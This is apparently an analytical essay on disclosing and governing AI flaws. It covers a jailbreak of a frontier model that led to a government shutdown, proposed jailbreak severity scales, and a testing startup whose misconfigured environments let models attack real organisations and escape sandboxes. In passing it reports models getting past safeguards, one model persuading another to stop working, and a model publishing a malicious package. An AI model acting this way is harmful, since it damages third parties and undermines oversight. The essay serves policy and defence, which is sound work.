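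Before publishing anything, a researcher can try another contact at the company, warn other affected developers and go to an intermediary. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other American universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC. The tool is still at an early stage, and developers don't have to cooperate with it.

Keeping the method secret weakens the threat. A vendor can deny a jailbreak that nobody else has seen, and readers can't tell a serious finding from an exaggerated one. Maple and colleagues suggest secure evidence stores, timestamped submissions and third-party checks for such disputes. An ignored researcher could give her prompts and the model's answers to an independent expert, who would repeat the attack and publicly confirm that it worked. The vendor could no longer dismiss the report, and attackers still wouldn't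 have the prompts.

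## Who should hear first of a serious jailbreak, and who judges it?

Rich Barton-Cooper got only an automated reply to his jailbreak report. When Amazon's researchers reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the US government reacted so strongly that Anthropic switched the model off worldwide within days. Many security experts thought the finding was too minor to justify this. Nobody had agreed beforehand who should hear about such a finding or who would decide how serious it was.

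### From a test to a worldwide shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 had strong safeguards against dangerous cyber requests, so Anthropic offered it to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models in cyber defence.

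Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but the researchers got it to identify some of them another way. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

This timeline combines Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* and a Fortune investigation by Herrera and Nolan (2026), *The week that changed AI*:

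| Date in 2026 (US Eastern Time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells US officials about the finding |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, according to one official |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
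| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives an export control order |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Jassy raised the finding on a call that White House officials had scheduled about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. According to Herrera and Nolan, he also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber abilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, Axios reports. President Trump approved the restriction, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account relayed in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

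The order required government approval before any foreign national could use the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone, though the order didn't directly tell it to.

### When did Anthropic know?

Under coordinated disclosure, Amazon should have told Anthropic first, and it probably did. Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" and that the situation escalated when Jassy spoke to the White House, but they don't date the notification. Three days before their article, Jeremy Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it was still unclear when Amazon first contacted Anthropic.

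Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Anthropic privately sent her the research and asked for her opinion. She adds that nobody expected export controls to follow. Anthropic therefore had the report before the order arrived. But it had released the model only on 9 June, so it had the finding for at most about two days before officials heard of it.

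In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order did not give specific details of the security concern. Anthropic may still have known about Amazon's finding, since a company can receive a bug report without knowing that the government considers the bug a threat to the country.

The two sides also disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no warning of a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. Nolan (2026) reports both versions in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*. Both could be true if officials spent the morning asking for changes without explaining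 how serious they thought the matter was.

It's also unclear why Amazon ran the test. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. If so, Amazon had a reason to report back to officials, who would soon have learned of the finding even if Amazon had told Anthropic first.

### Was it a dangerous jailbreak?

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The news site Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

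Anthropic replied that attackers didn't need Fable 5 for this. It tested several weaker models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and many of them found the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that US export controls don't cover, could both find the flaws and reproduce the exploit.

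Moussouris went further and denied that Amazon had bypassed a safeguard. In her view, the model had done ordinary defensive work, since people who protect software need to find flaws, repair them and test the repairs. She concluded that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at defence. Andrew Morris, founder of the security company GreyNoise Intelligence, also thought the flaws Amazon reportedly found were far from alarming, according to iClarified's (2026) summary of his comments to the *Wall Street Journal*.

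About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris says the colleagues who signed with her hadn't read Amazon's report, so their support is weaker evidence than it looks. They could judge how useful the model was to defenders, but they had to rely on others' accounts of what the researchers had found.

Accounts also differed on whether Fable 5 had produced a working exploit. iClarified's summary said there was no evidence that Amazon's researchers had got working exploit code out of the model, and Moussouris described only scripts for testing patches. Anthropic later confirmed that the model had demonstrated one exploit. These accounts may describe the same thing, since one way to test a patch is to try the original attack again. But "a script that tests a patch" sounds much safer to an official than "code that exploits a flaw".

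Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the results in the report weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence about the technique. The known and planted flaws may have been easy enough for both weak and strong models to find. To learn whether the technique exposed the model's unusual abilities, somebody would have to try it on flaws that only Mythos 5 can normally find.

As an invented example, suppose testers collect 100 difficult flaws, of which a weaker public model finds 10 and Mythos 5 finds 60. If Fable 5 finds 12 with the jailbreak, the jailbreak has unlocked 2 of the 50 flaws that separate the other two models, or 4%. If Fable 5 finds 55, it has unlocked 90%. A test like this could have settled much of the argument. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report.

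### Everyone had something at stake

Anthropic had the clearest reason to call the finding minor. It had recently raised money at a $965 billion valuation and filed to list its shares, and the order took its best product off the market.

Amazon's interests are less clear. It has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with chips, but it also develops competing models. The Miami Herald reports that the shutdown hurt Amazon's own cloud business, which offers Anthropic's models to customers, so this would have been an expensive way to damage a competitor. One Amazon engineer told Fortune that employees joked their company had "snitched", but Jassy may have mentioned a worrying result without expecting such a severe response.

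The administration already distrusted Anthropic. The two had fought over whether the military could use Anthropic's models without restrictions, and the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk. Officials were also unhappy that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to an approved list of 111 that would get Mythos. Herrera and Nolan write that, according to the *Washington Post*, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's finding may therefore have given officials an occasion to do what some of them already wanted. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute played a part. Senator Mark Warner, who generally favours closer scrutiny of AI, questioned whether the decision was really about security.

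Moussouris wasn't a disinterested judge either. Anthropic chose her, her company sells help with managing software flaws, and she had spent years negotiating exemptions for defenders from an earlier set of export controls. She also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, so the government had reason to take her seriously. But according to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat" and that hiring her may have made matters worse. Her perceived politics are a poor reason to dismiss a technical review, but the reaction shows how little an expert's qualifications help once one side in a dispute has picked her.

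### A fix that blocks more than the jailbreak

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, users are notified and the request goes to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had also put limits on AI development into the same release, but those were hidden.

Blocking 99% of jailbreak attempts doesn't reliably stop somebody who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. In practice, the attempts wouldn't be independent, and Anthropic could notice the repetition and ban the account. The company also says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

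The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during everyday coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't said how much more often, but even a small increase can affect many people. Suppose users send a million harmless coding requests a day and attackers try the technique 100 times. If the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 0.5% of the harmless requests, it blocks 5,000 of them to stop 99 attacks, or about 50 for each attack. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already found the first version too restrictive.

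The benefit is less obvious, because Anthropic found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same flaws as Fable 5. Sending a blocked request to Opus 4.8 may therefore still give the attacker the answer. If Anthropic is right that the finding was minor, the fix adds little security to justify its false alarms. Its main effect may have been to give the government a reason to lift the controls.

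Moussouris was wrong that nobody could fix the behaviour, at least for this technique, but right that a fix would have a downside for defenders. On 2 July, the day after Fable 5 returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that still blocked legitimate security work.

The case also shows how cautious safeguards can make a company look less safe. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifier should unblock some of these requests and nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and says that Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within it. But with a larger margin, researchers can unblock more harmless behaviour, and each success looks like a broken safeguard. A developer that blocks less would get fewer such reports,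 even if its model was more dangerous. If governments react to every jailbreak regardless of what it unblocks, they will punish the more cautious company.

### Four criteria for severity

Anthropic blamed some of the confusion on the lack of a common way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. In software security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates flaws on a shared scale. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that AI companies have now concluded that they need a shared scale too, as people who manage software flaws did years ago.

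Anthropic's proposal, which it began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, has four criteria for judging a jailbreak. Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and models already available. Breadth is the number of different harmful tasks it works on. The other two concern how soon it could cause harm. Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack, and discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

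In early July Anthropic published a draft scale with five levels, from "informational" to "critical", each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain gets the lowest level. Otherwise, the sum of its four scores sets a provisional level, which raters may raise but not lower. They might raise it if one of the model's answers is dangerous enough on its own, or if no fix is likely soon because the jailbreak relies on a fundamental ability. Moussouris had made a similar point about Amazon's finding, but she saw it as a reason to leave the ability alone.

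Anthropic uses Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021, to show how a jailbreak's score can fall over time. A jailbreak that led a model to this flaw before any other tool could find it would have been severe, but today it would add no capability, because every scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft of November 2026 has nearly the same criteria under slightly different names. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic, a founding member, helped to write the Forum's version. The Forum scores each criterion from zero to three. The last two columns below give illustrative, unofficial scores for Amazon's finding and for an imagined universal jailbreak that experts find after weeks of work and report privately.

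| Criterion | Zero | Three | Amazon's finding | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0 | 3 |
| Breadth | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of cyber work | 1 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | An expert must keep steering the model | A novice can automate an attack with little effort | 1 | 2 |
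| Discoverability | Needs a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up | 2 | 1 |

Amazon's finding gets 1 for breadth because it worked on several flaws but only one kind of task, and 1 for ease because Moussouris says the researchers had to do several steps by hand. Discoverability was perhaps 2 when Amazon reported the finding, but it rose to 3 within days because people arguing over the shutdown described the technique in public. That did little harm on Fable 5, which was already offline. If the government had reacted as publicly but left the model running, attackers could have read about the technique before Anthropic blocked it.

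Amazon's finding counts as informational because it scored zero for capability gain, and that zero depends on Anthropic's tests. An official who thought the technique might also work on harder flaws could give it a 1. The total would then be 5 out of 12, compared with 9 for the universal jailbreak, and the finding would no longer count as informational. A shared scale therefore narrows the disagreement to one score that researchers can check by experiment.

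A scale can also favour the people who write it. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* agrees that the jailbreak was minor at most, but argues that the company is trying to write rules for the whole industry. Anthropic's criteria give its own incident the lowest possible score, but they are still sensible, because a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new is less urgent. The greater weakness is that Anthropic's draft names no independent body to do the scoring, so the rule against lowering a provisional level does little to restrain a developer that chose the original scores itself.

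### What changed after June

The Forum's scale is still a draft, so a dispute like June's could still begin without an agreed one.

Anthropic's HackerOne programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 was open by early July, and the company said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It also published a list of what the classifiers should and shouldn't block, which helps researchers tell a real bypass from a request the model was always meant to answer. Neither announcement commits Anthropic to publishing how many reports it receives, how it rates them or how long fixes take.

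Anthropic also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to let officials test new safeguards. Next time, officials may hear of a finding from Anthropic's staff, along with the company's assessment, rather than from an investor's chief executive. That should make misunderstandings less likely, but it also lets the company describe the problem first.

Independent tests have since partly supported Anthropic. Anthropic says CAISI, the US government's testing centre, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". FAR.AI also failed to break Fable 5 in tests it published in late July, but those tests came after the new classifier, so they can't show whether the safeguards were good enough in June.

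### The reaction can do more harm than the flaw

Most of the known harm here came from the response, whereas in the earlier examples it came from what attackers learned through disclosure. Defenders lost access to Fable 5 for more than 18 days. Glasswing partners also lost access to Mythos 5, although they didn't need a jailbreak because they already had permission to use it with fewer safeguards. Some US organisations got Mythos 5 back after two weeks, but partners elsewhere were still waiting when Fable 5 returned. Meanwhile, attackers could still use other models, including those that had matched Fable 5's results.

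Researchers and companies may also report less in future. Amazon followed the usual rule by telling the vendor, and its finding still led to a shutdown. A researcher who wants defenders to keep a useful model might now hesitate to report a small flaw in it. A developer might discourage outside tests or share less with officials. Nolan reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might share less with officials.

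The pressure did have some effect. Within three weeks Anthropic had a new classifier, a draft severity scale and a public reporting programme. By contrast, Barton-Cooper's report to SpaceXAI had produced no visible result after ten months. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic might well have acted more slowly without the threat, but the government could have set a deadline for a fix instead of cutting off every user on the same day.

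For a hosted model, the developer should hear first because only the developer can fix it. If the finding could be serious, a government body with technical staff should hear at about the same time, before political leaders have to decide. CAISI could have tried Amazon's technique on Fable 5 and compared the results with those from Mythos 5 and several weaker models. In the meantime, Anthropic could probably have sent every request involving software flaws to Opus 4.8. That would have inconvenienced some defenders but left Fable 5 available for everything else.

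CAISI shouldn't make the final judgment alone, though, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which imposed the controls. Developers and the government could agree on a small panel of outside experts who would see the full evidence and publish a severity score with brief reasons. Choosing the members before a dispute would make it harder for either side to dismiss them as the other's allies. The panel would need to reach its decision within a few days and keep the technique secret.

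Officials couldn't wait for such a panel if criminals or a foreign government were already using a jailbreak to attack people. They would have good reason to demand immediate restrictions, but they should also show the developer their evidence, which would help it find the accounts responsible. If the government really suspected in June that a Chinese-linked group was using the technique, it apparently never told the company, which could have checked.

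## Can a startup that sells security tests be left to oversee itself?

The developer, the government and several outside experts learned of Amazon's finding about Fable 5 within days and argued about it in public. When a testing startup makes a mistake, perhaps only the startup and the companies that pay it will know. In the best documented case, a misconfigured test environment at Irregular let models from four developers attack real organisations.

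### Who pays the tester

Irregular's customers are the companies whose models it tests. In *Partnering with Irregular*, Sequoia Capital, which had just invested in the company, names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says that developers cite Irregular's evaluations in their system cards. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* puts its revenue at "millions" a year and lists the UK government as a partner. According to Ynetnews' *Meet the gatekeepers of AI*, Irregular's founders thought the problems they worked on interested fewer than 20 organisations in the world. A company with so few possible customers depends heavily on each one, and each customer also decides whether to give Irregular access to its next unreleased model.

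Auditors have a similar problem, since they are paid by the companies whose books they check. US law therefore bars them from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the public companies they audit. No such rule applies to companies that test AI models. Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo told Globes, in *Irregular raising funds at $1.5b valuation*, that the company also strengthens models' defences and helps to train them to be safer. If it later tests a model that it helped to train, it is partly checking its own work.

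It's hard to say which way these incentives would skew a result. A developer about to release a model would usually like to hear that it is safe, but a startup looking for customers and investors gains from alarming findings. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Securing the AI Frontier*, chief executive Dan Lahav described a simulated security task in which one model decided it had worked enough and persuaded another to take a break too. The story is good advertising for a company that sells protection from such behaviour, however rare it may be. Critics have attacked Irregular's containment and candour, but those discussed below don't accuse it of altering a result.

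Competition on speed probably matters more for safety. Sequoia Capital reports that customers praise Irregular's "unmatched pace". A customer can easily see whether the results arrived in two days, but not whether somebody first checked that the test machine was offline. A competitor that takes an extra day for such checks could lose the contract without the customer learning why it was slower.

### Why a well-meaning firm spends too little on safety

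When a test goes wrong, most of the harm may fall on people who have no contract with the tester. Economists call this an external cost. Suppose each accident costs the testing firm $100,000 in lost work and costs outsiders $900,000. The table shows the average cost per evaluation for three levels of control the firm can choose from (all the figures are invented).

| Controls | Chance of an accident | Cost of controls | Accident cost to firm | Accident cost to strangers | Firm's total | Everyone's total |
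|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $0 | $2,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Basic | 0.5% | $1,000 | $500 | $4,500 | $1,500 | $6,000 |
| Strict | 0.1% | $4,000 | $100 | $900 | $4,100 | $5,000 |

Basic controls are the cheapest option for the firm. Strict controls would cost it $2,600 more per evaluation but save third parties $3,600, so they would be cheaper overall. The firm still has a reason to take some care, because having no controls would cost it more than having basic ones.

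This can happen even if nobody at the firm is callous. A firm that runs 40 evaluations a year with basic controls would have an accident about once every five years. Its staff could go years without one and sincerely believe their controls were good enough. If they adopted the strict controls anyway, they would have to charge more than an equally lucky competitor that kept the basic ones.

Strict controls are cheaper for the firm only if it expects to bear at least $750,000 of the $1 million cost of each accident. Requiring it to compensate strangers in full would achieve this if every victim found out, but the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. If only half of all victims discover an accident and prove who caused it, the firm expects to bear $550,000, and basic controls are cheaper.

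### What Irregular told the public

Irregular told its clients promptly, notifying OpenAI two days after Anthropic informed it of the incidents on 27 July. The public had to wait much longer. Constantin (2026) argues in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that the developers' separate announcements affected how people understood the events. If four laboratories had each lost control of a model, that would be evidence about the models, but a single misconfigured environment is a problem of supplier management.

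On 7 August a reporter asked Irregular whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. A spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details" (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular has since confirmed that it told the relevant developers in late July and that Google's case was part of the same issue, so it already knew about a fourth client when it declined to answer.

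Irregular published its post-mortem later in August. The opening summary said the post had been timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". But Google made no public comment until 18 September, so anyone who read the summary in August would have wrongly thought that every relevant customer had already commented. Further down, Irregular wrote more cautiously that it had waited for "some of the relevant parties". A duty of confidentiality may have prevented it from naming Google, but it could still have said that there were other cases it wasn't free to describe.

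### The critics' objections

In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, security specialists' plainest complaint is that Irregular never said how many incidents there were, and used words such as "several" and "a handful" instead. Irregular did give a rate, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, but nobody outside the company can check it without the number of incidents or simulations. Irregular could have given a total without identifying any client.

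Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected to Irregular's claim that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same cause. Several break-ins with a shared cause are still separate incidents, especially for the organisations affected. Woodward also thought Irregular contradicted itself by later saying that internet access was related to many incidents at multiple organisations. This second objection seems less convincing, since Irregular may have meant AISI's tests as well as its own.

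Woodward noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for using a real company's name. It blamed human error, said that the website was little known, and warned that somebody may register a matching name after a test has been designed. The first two are compatible, since a hurried check could easily miss an obscure site. The third applies only if the site was newer than the test, which Irregular could have settled by giving the year of registration without revealing the name. The timing affects the remedy, because repeating the name check before each run helps with new sites but doesn't fix a poor check.

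Irregular also wrote that it had no evidence that any customer's systems had been breached or data leaked. Woodward called this probably true but possibly misleading. The customers were Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google, not the organisations whose data the models reached.

Other critics focused on monitoring. Irregular said its logs were too large for manual review to be enough, yet promised much more manual review. Justin Elze, of the security consultancy TrustedSec, said this seemed like a problem to solve "before offering your testing services". Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called the post "full of excuses". Nevo answered in Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* that models find unconventional ways around existing tools, so even the largest companies sometimes fall back on manual work. This is a fair defence of reading logs by hand, but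 the missing precaution here was a simple check of the internet connection.

The most serious objection may be that the post gave no dates for the promised improvements, named no one responsible for them and set no measure of success. "Nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader," Woodward said. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* likewise found few details of what the company had fixed. Lahav published an 11,000-word essay in August, but Bloomberg reported that it was about the future of AI security and didn't address the specifics of the failure.

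One of The Record's criticisms is that Irregular hadn't said whether it had notified the victims, but the current version of the post mentions twice that they had been notified.

### The founders' replies

Irregular's founders have accepted some of the blame. Lahav told Globes that there was "one failure on our end", a single configuration error that affected many tests. Nevo told Calcalist, in *We still have a lot to improve*, that more research was needed to produce suitable tools. Irregular has promised to document each test's setup with its client, create an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment, and publish a white paper on good practice.

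Nevo thinks Anthropic shares responsibility for the malicious software package that Claude published. He said Anthropic had given the model instructions that Irregular couldn't see, and that these helped mislead it about where it was. Anthropic's account partly supports him, since the company says it told Claude in its own prompt that there was no internet access. If he is right, Irregular was running attacks without knowing everything Claude had been told, which is a good reason to require both companies to approve one written description of each test.

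He also argues that the field is new and that some of its problems are scientifically unsolved. Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of the competing tester Gray Swan, similarly said in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) that companies could follow every best practice and probably still need new ones. That may explain OpenAI's escape, but it's a weak excuse for Irregular's wrong setting. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Semafor that keeping tested models off the internet was a matter of "basic control measures".

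### How the UK institute reported its own failure

AISI published its incident report in early August, just over a week after detecting the problem. The two accounts differ most in what an outsider can verify.

| | AISI | Irregular |
|---|---|---|
| Number of incidents | 19 actions, in 10 of 122 runs | No total |
| Models involved | Named | Left to its clients to name |
| Time of detection | Given | Not given |
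| People affected | Notified | Notified, according to Irregular |
| Independent review | Promised, by METR | None announced |

AISI's findings were easier to publish because it found no evidence of real harm and doesn't rely on fees from developers. But it does depend on developers for access to unreleased models, and it still published findings that embarrassed two of them. An organization that depends on developers can therefore still publish a frank report.

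Irregular did better than AISI in one respect, by notifying OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. AISI detected its problem on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. Irregular was quick to inform its customers but slow to inform everyone else, as one would expect from its incentives.

### Making the tester pay

Computer misuse law is poorly suited to accidents because it focuses mainly on intent. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, prosecutors must show that a person meant to gain access and knew it was unauthorised. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also requires intentional access, and victims who sue usually have to show at least $5,000 in losses. Irregular's staff thought the models were attacking a simulation.

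A negligence claim fits the facts better. The victim would argue that a reasonable tester would have checked the connection, and could point to the practices the US agencies published in October. But courts in many American states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and the victim would also have to show how much of the fault was Irregular's and how much the developer's. When Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had contacted them, none answered.

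Legislators could make firms pay for any damage caused by their tests of agents with reduced safeguards, even if the firms were careful, as the law already does for people who use explosives. This would push firms towards the strict controls in the example, provided that victims found out, so the law would also need to make testers tell them.

It would also need to ensure that firms could pay for the harm they caused. A five-person startup could cause more damage than it could pay for, and Irregular's $80 million in funding is unusual. Compulsory insurance would help. In the example, a firm that runs 100 evaluations a year causes strangers an average of $450,000 of harm with basic controls and $90,000 with strict ones. An insurer that based premiums on expected harm would charge the firm $360,000 less if it spent the extra $300,000 on strict controls. But the insurer would have to inspect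 those controls, and it has few past accidents to base its prices on.

### What clients can demand

The SC Media commentary proposes that contracts give clients the right to have old runs checked whenever a serious defect is found. It also proposes that the tester notify every client whose runs used the faulty setup, even if it found the fault while working for someone else. Irregular did this in July and, as far as is known, was not obliged to. A written requirement would help smaller clients most, because they can't count on a call from the founders.

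These clauses protect the client, but third parties benefit only if the contract also requires the tester to find and warn them. The client has little selfish reason to pay for that.

The AI developers that hire a testing startup can also inspect it. Anthropic has promised more rigorous checks of its vendors, and was arranging for METR to review all the transcripts. OpenAI said it would review how it identifies riskier tests, approves internet access, and sets rules for monitoring and stopping a run. Such checks are probably the quickest remedy, because developers already have the logs and the expertise. But developers also set the release dates that rush testers, and they may prefer to keep accidents quiet, as Google's late announcement suggests.

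An outside evaluator working inside the testing firm could look out for people who aren't clients. She would need access to the logs, the power to stop a run and permission to report accidents to a public body. If the firm paid her and could dismiss her, she would have the same conflict of interest as the firm, so it would be better to pay her from a common fund supported by several developers or a government. It could also be difficult to find enough evaluators. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all turned to METR after their incidents in the summer, which suggests that few organisations can do this work.

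### Registers and licences

California legislators have proposed two ways of overseeing the people who check AI. The 2025 version of AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits, and would have given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. Early drafts of SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify developers' models, and certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits.

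Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 would have done much to prevent Irregular's failure. A private capability test for a developer might not have counted as an audit under AB 1405, and enrolment wouldn't have shown whether a test machine was connected to the internet. SB 813 was about certifying models, so it wouldn't have covered a startup that only ran tests under contract unless the startup applied to become a certifying body. A law meant to prevent accidents like those of 2026 would have to cover how safely tests are run as well as whether the results are reported honestly.

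A full licence could do that, but it would also have drawbacks. If meeting the conditions cost $300,000 a year, a startup with $3 million in revenue would spend a tenth of its income on them, while a company with $300 million would spend a thousandth. Some small testers would close or never open, leaving developers with fewer independent firms to choose from. The remaining firms might be large consultancies that already sell the same developers other services.

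Licensing would also make testers dependent on officials. A firm that needs a permit may hesitate to publish results that embarrass the government, and officials already feuding with a company, as the White House was with Anthropic, could pressure the firms that test its models. A British licensing office might also be reluctant to suspend Irregular, because the UK government uses the firm's work to judge models' cyber abilities.

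### Did clients discipline Irregular?

Opponents of licensing can argue that regulation is unnecessary because customers will punish a careless supplier. Irregular's customers did get it to change, and probably faster than a regulator could have. A person familiar with the matter told Semafor in early August that the company had cut off internet access for all the models it tests and didn't plan to restore access until it had a new containment process.

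There is little sign that clients or investors punished Irregular. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with it, according to Globes. Nevo claimed in September that the company had lost no clients, had stronger relationships with them and was getting more job applications. That month Globes reported that Irregular was raising money at a valuation of $1.5 billion, more than three times its valuation a year earlier, in a round led by Thrive Capital and Greenoaks Capital. Thrive is also a major investor in OpenAI, so the deal would give one of OpenAI's owners a stake in one of OpenAI's testers.

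This evidence has limits. The funding round wasn't complete, Irregular didn't comment on it, and investors may simply have been betting on demand for AI security. Clients may have stayed because replacing a specialised tester takes time, or because a firm that has just had an accident may be more careful than its competitors. They may also have imposed stricter terms in private. Still, other startups deciding whether to spend an extra day on checks or deliver sooner will have seen that the accidents didn't visibly hurt Irregular's business.

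Governments did even less to change that calculation. The American and Australian guidance on testing is voluntary, and Australia's planned rules may not cover startups like Irregular. In August The Record couldn't find out whether any regulator or police force had begun investigating the break-ins.

A narrower duty would avoid most of the problems of a licence. The law could require any firm that runs agents with reduced safeguards to register, warn victims, report accidents to a public body within a few days and let an inspector read its logs. The public body would publish the number of accidents at each firm. Nobody would need an official's permission to run a test, and researchers who only type jailbreaks into a chatbot would be exempt. Under such a law, Irregular would have had to report Google's case in the summer, whether or not Google was ready to talk about it.
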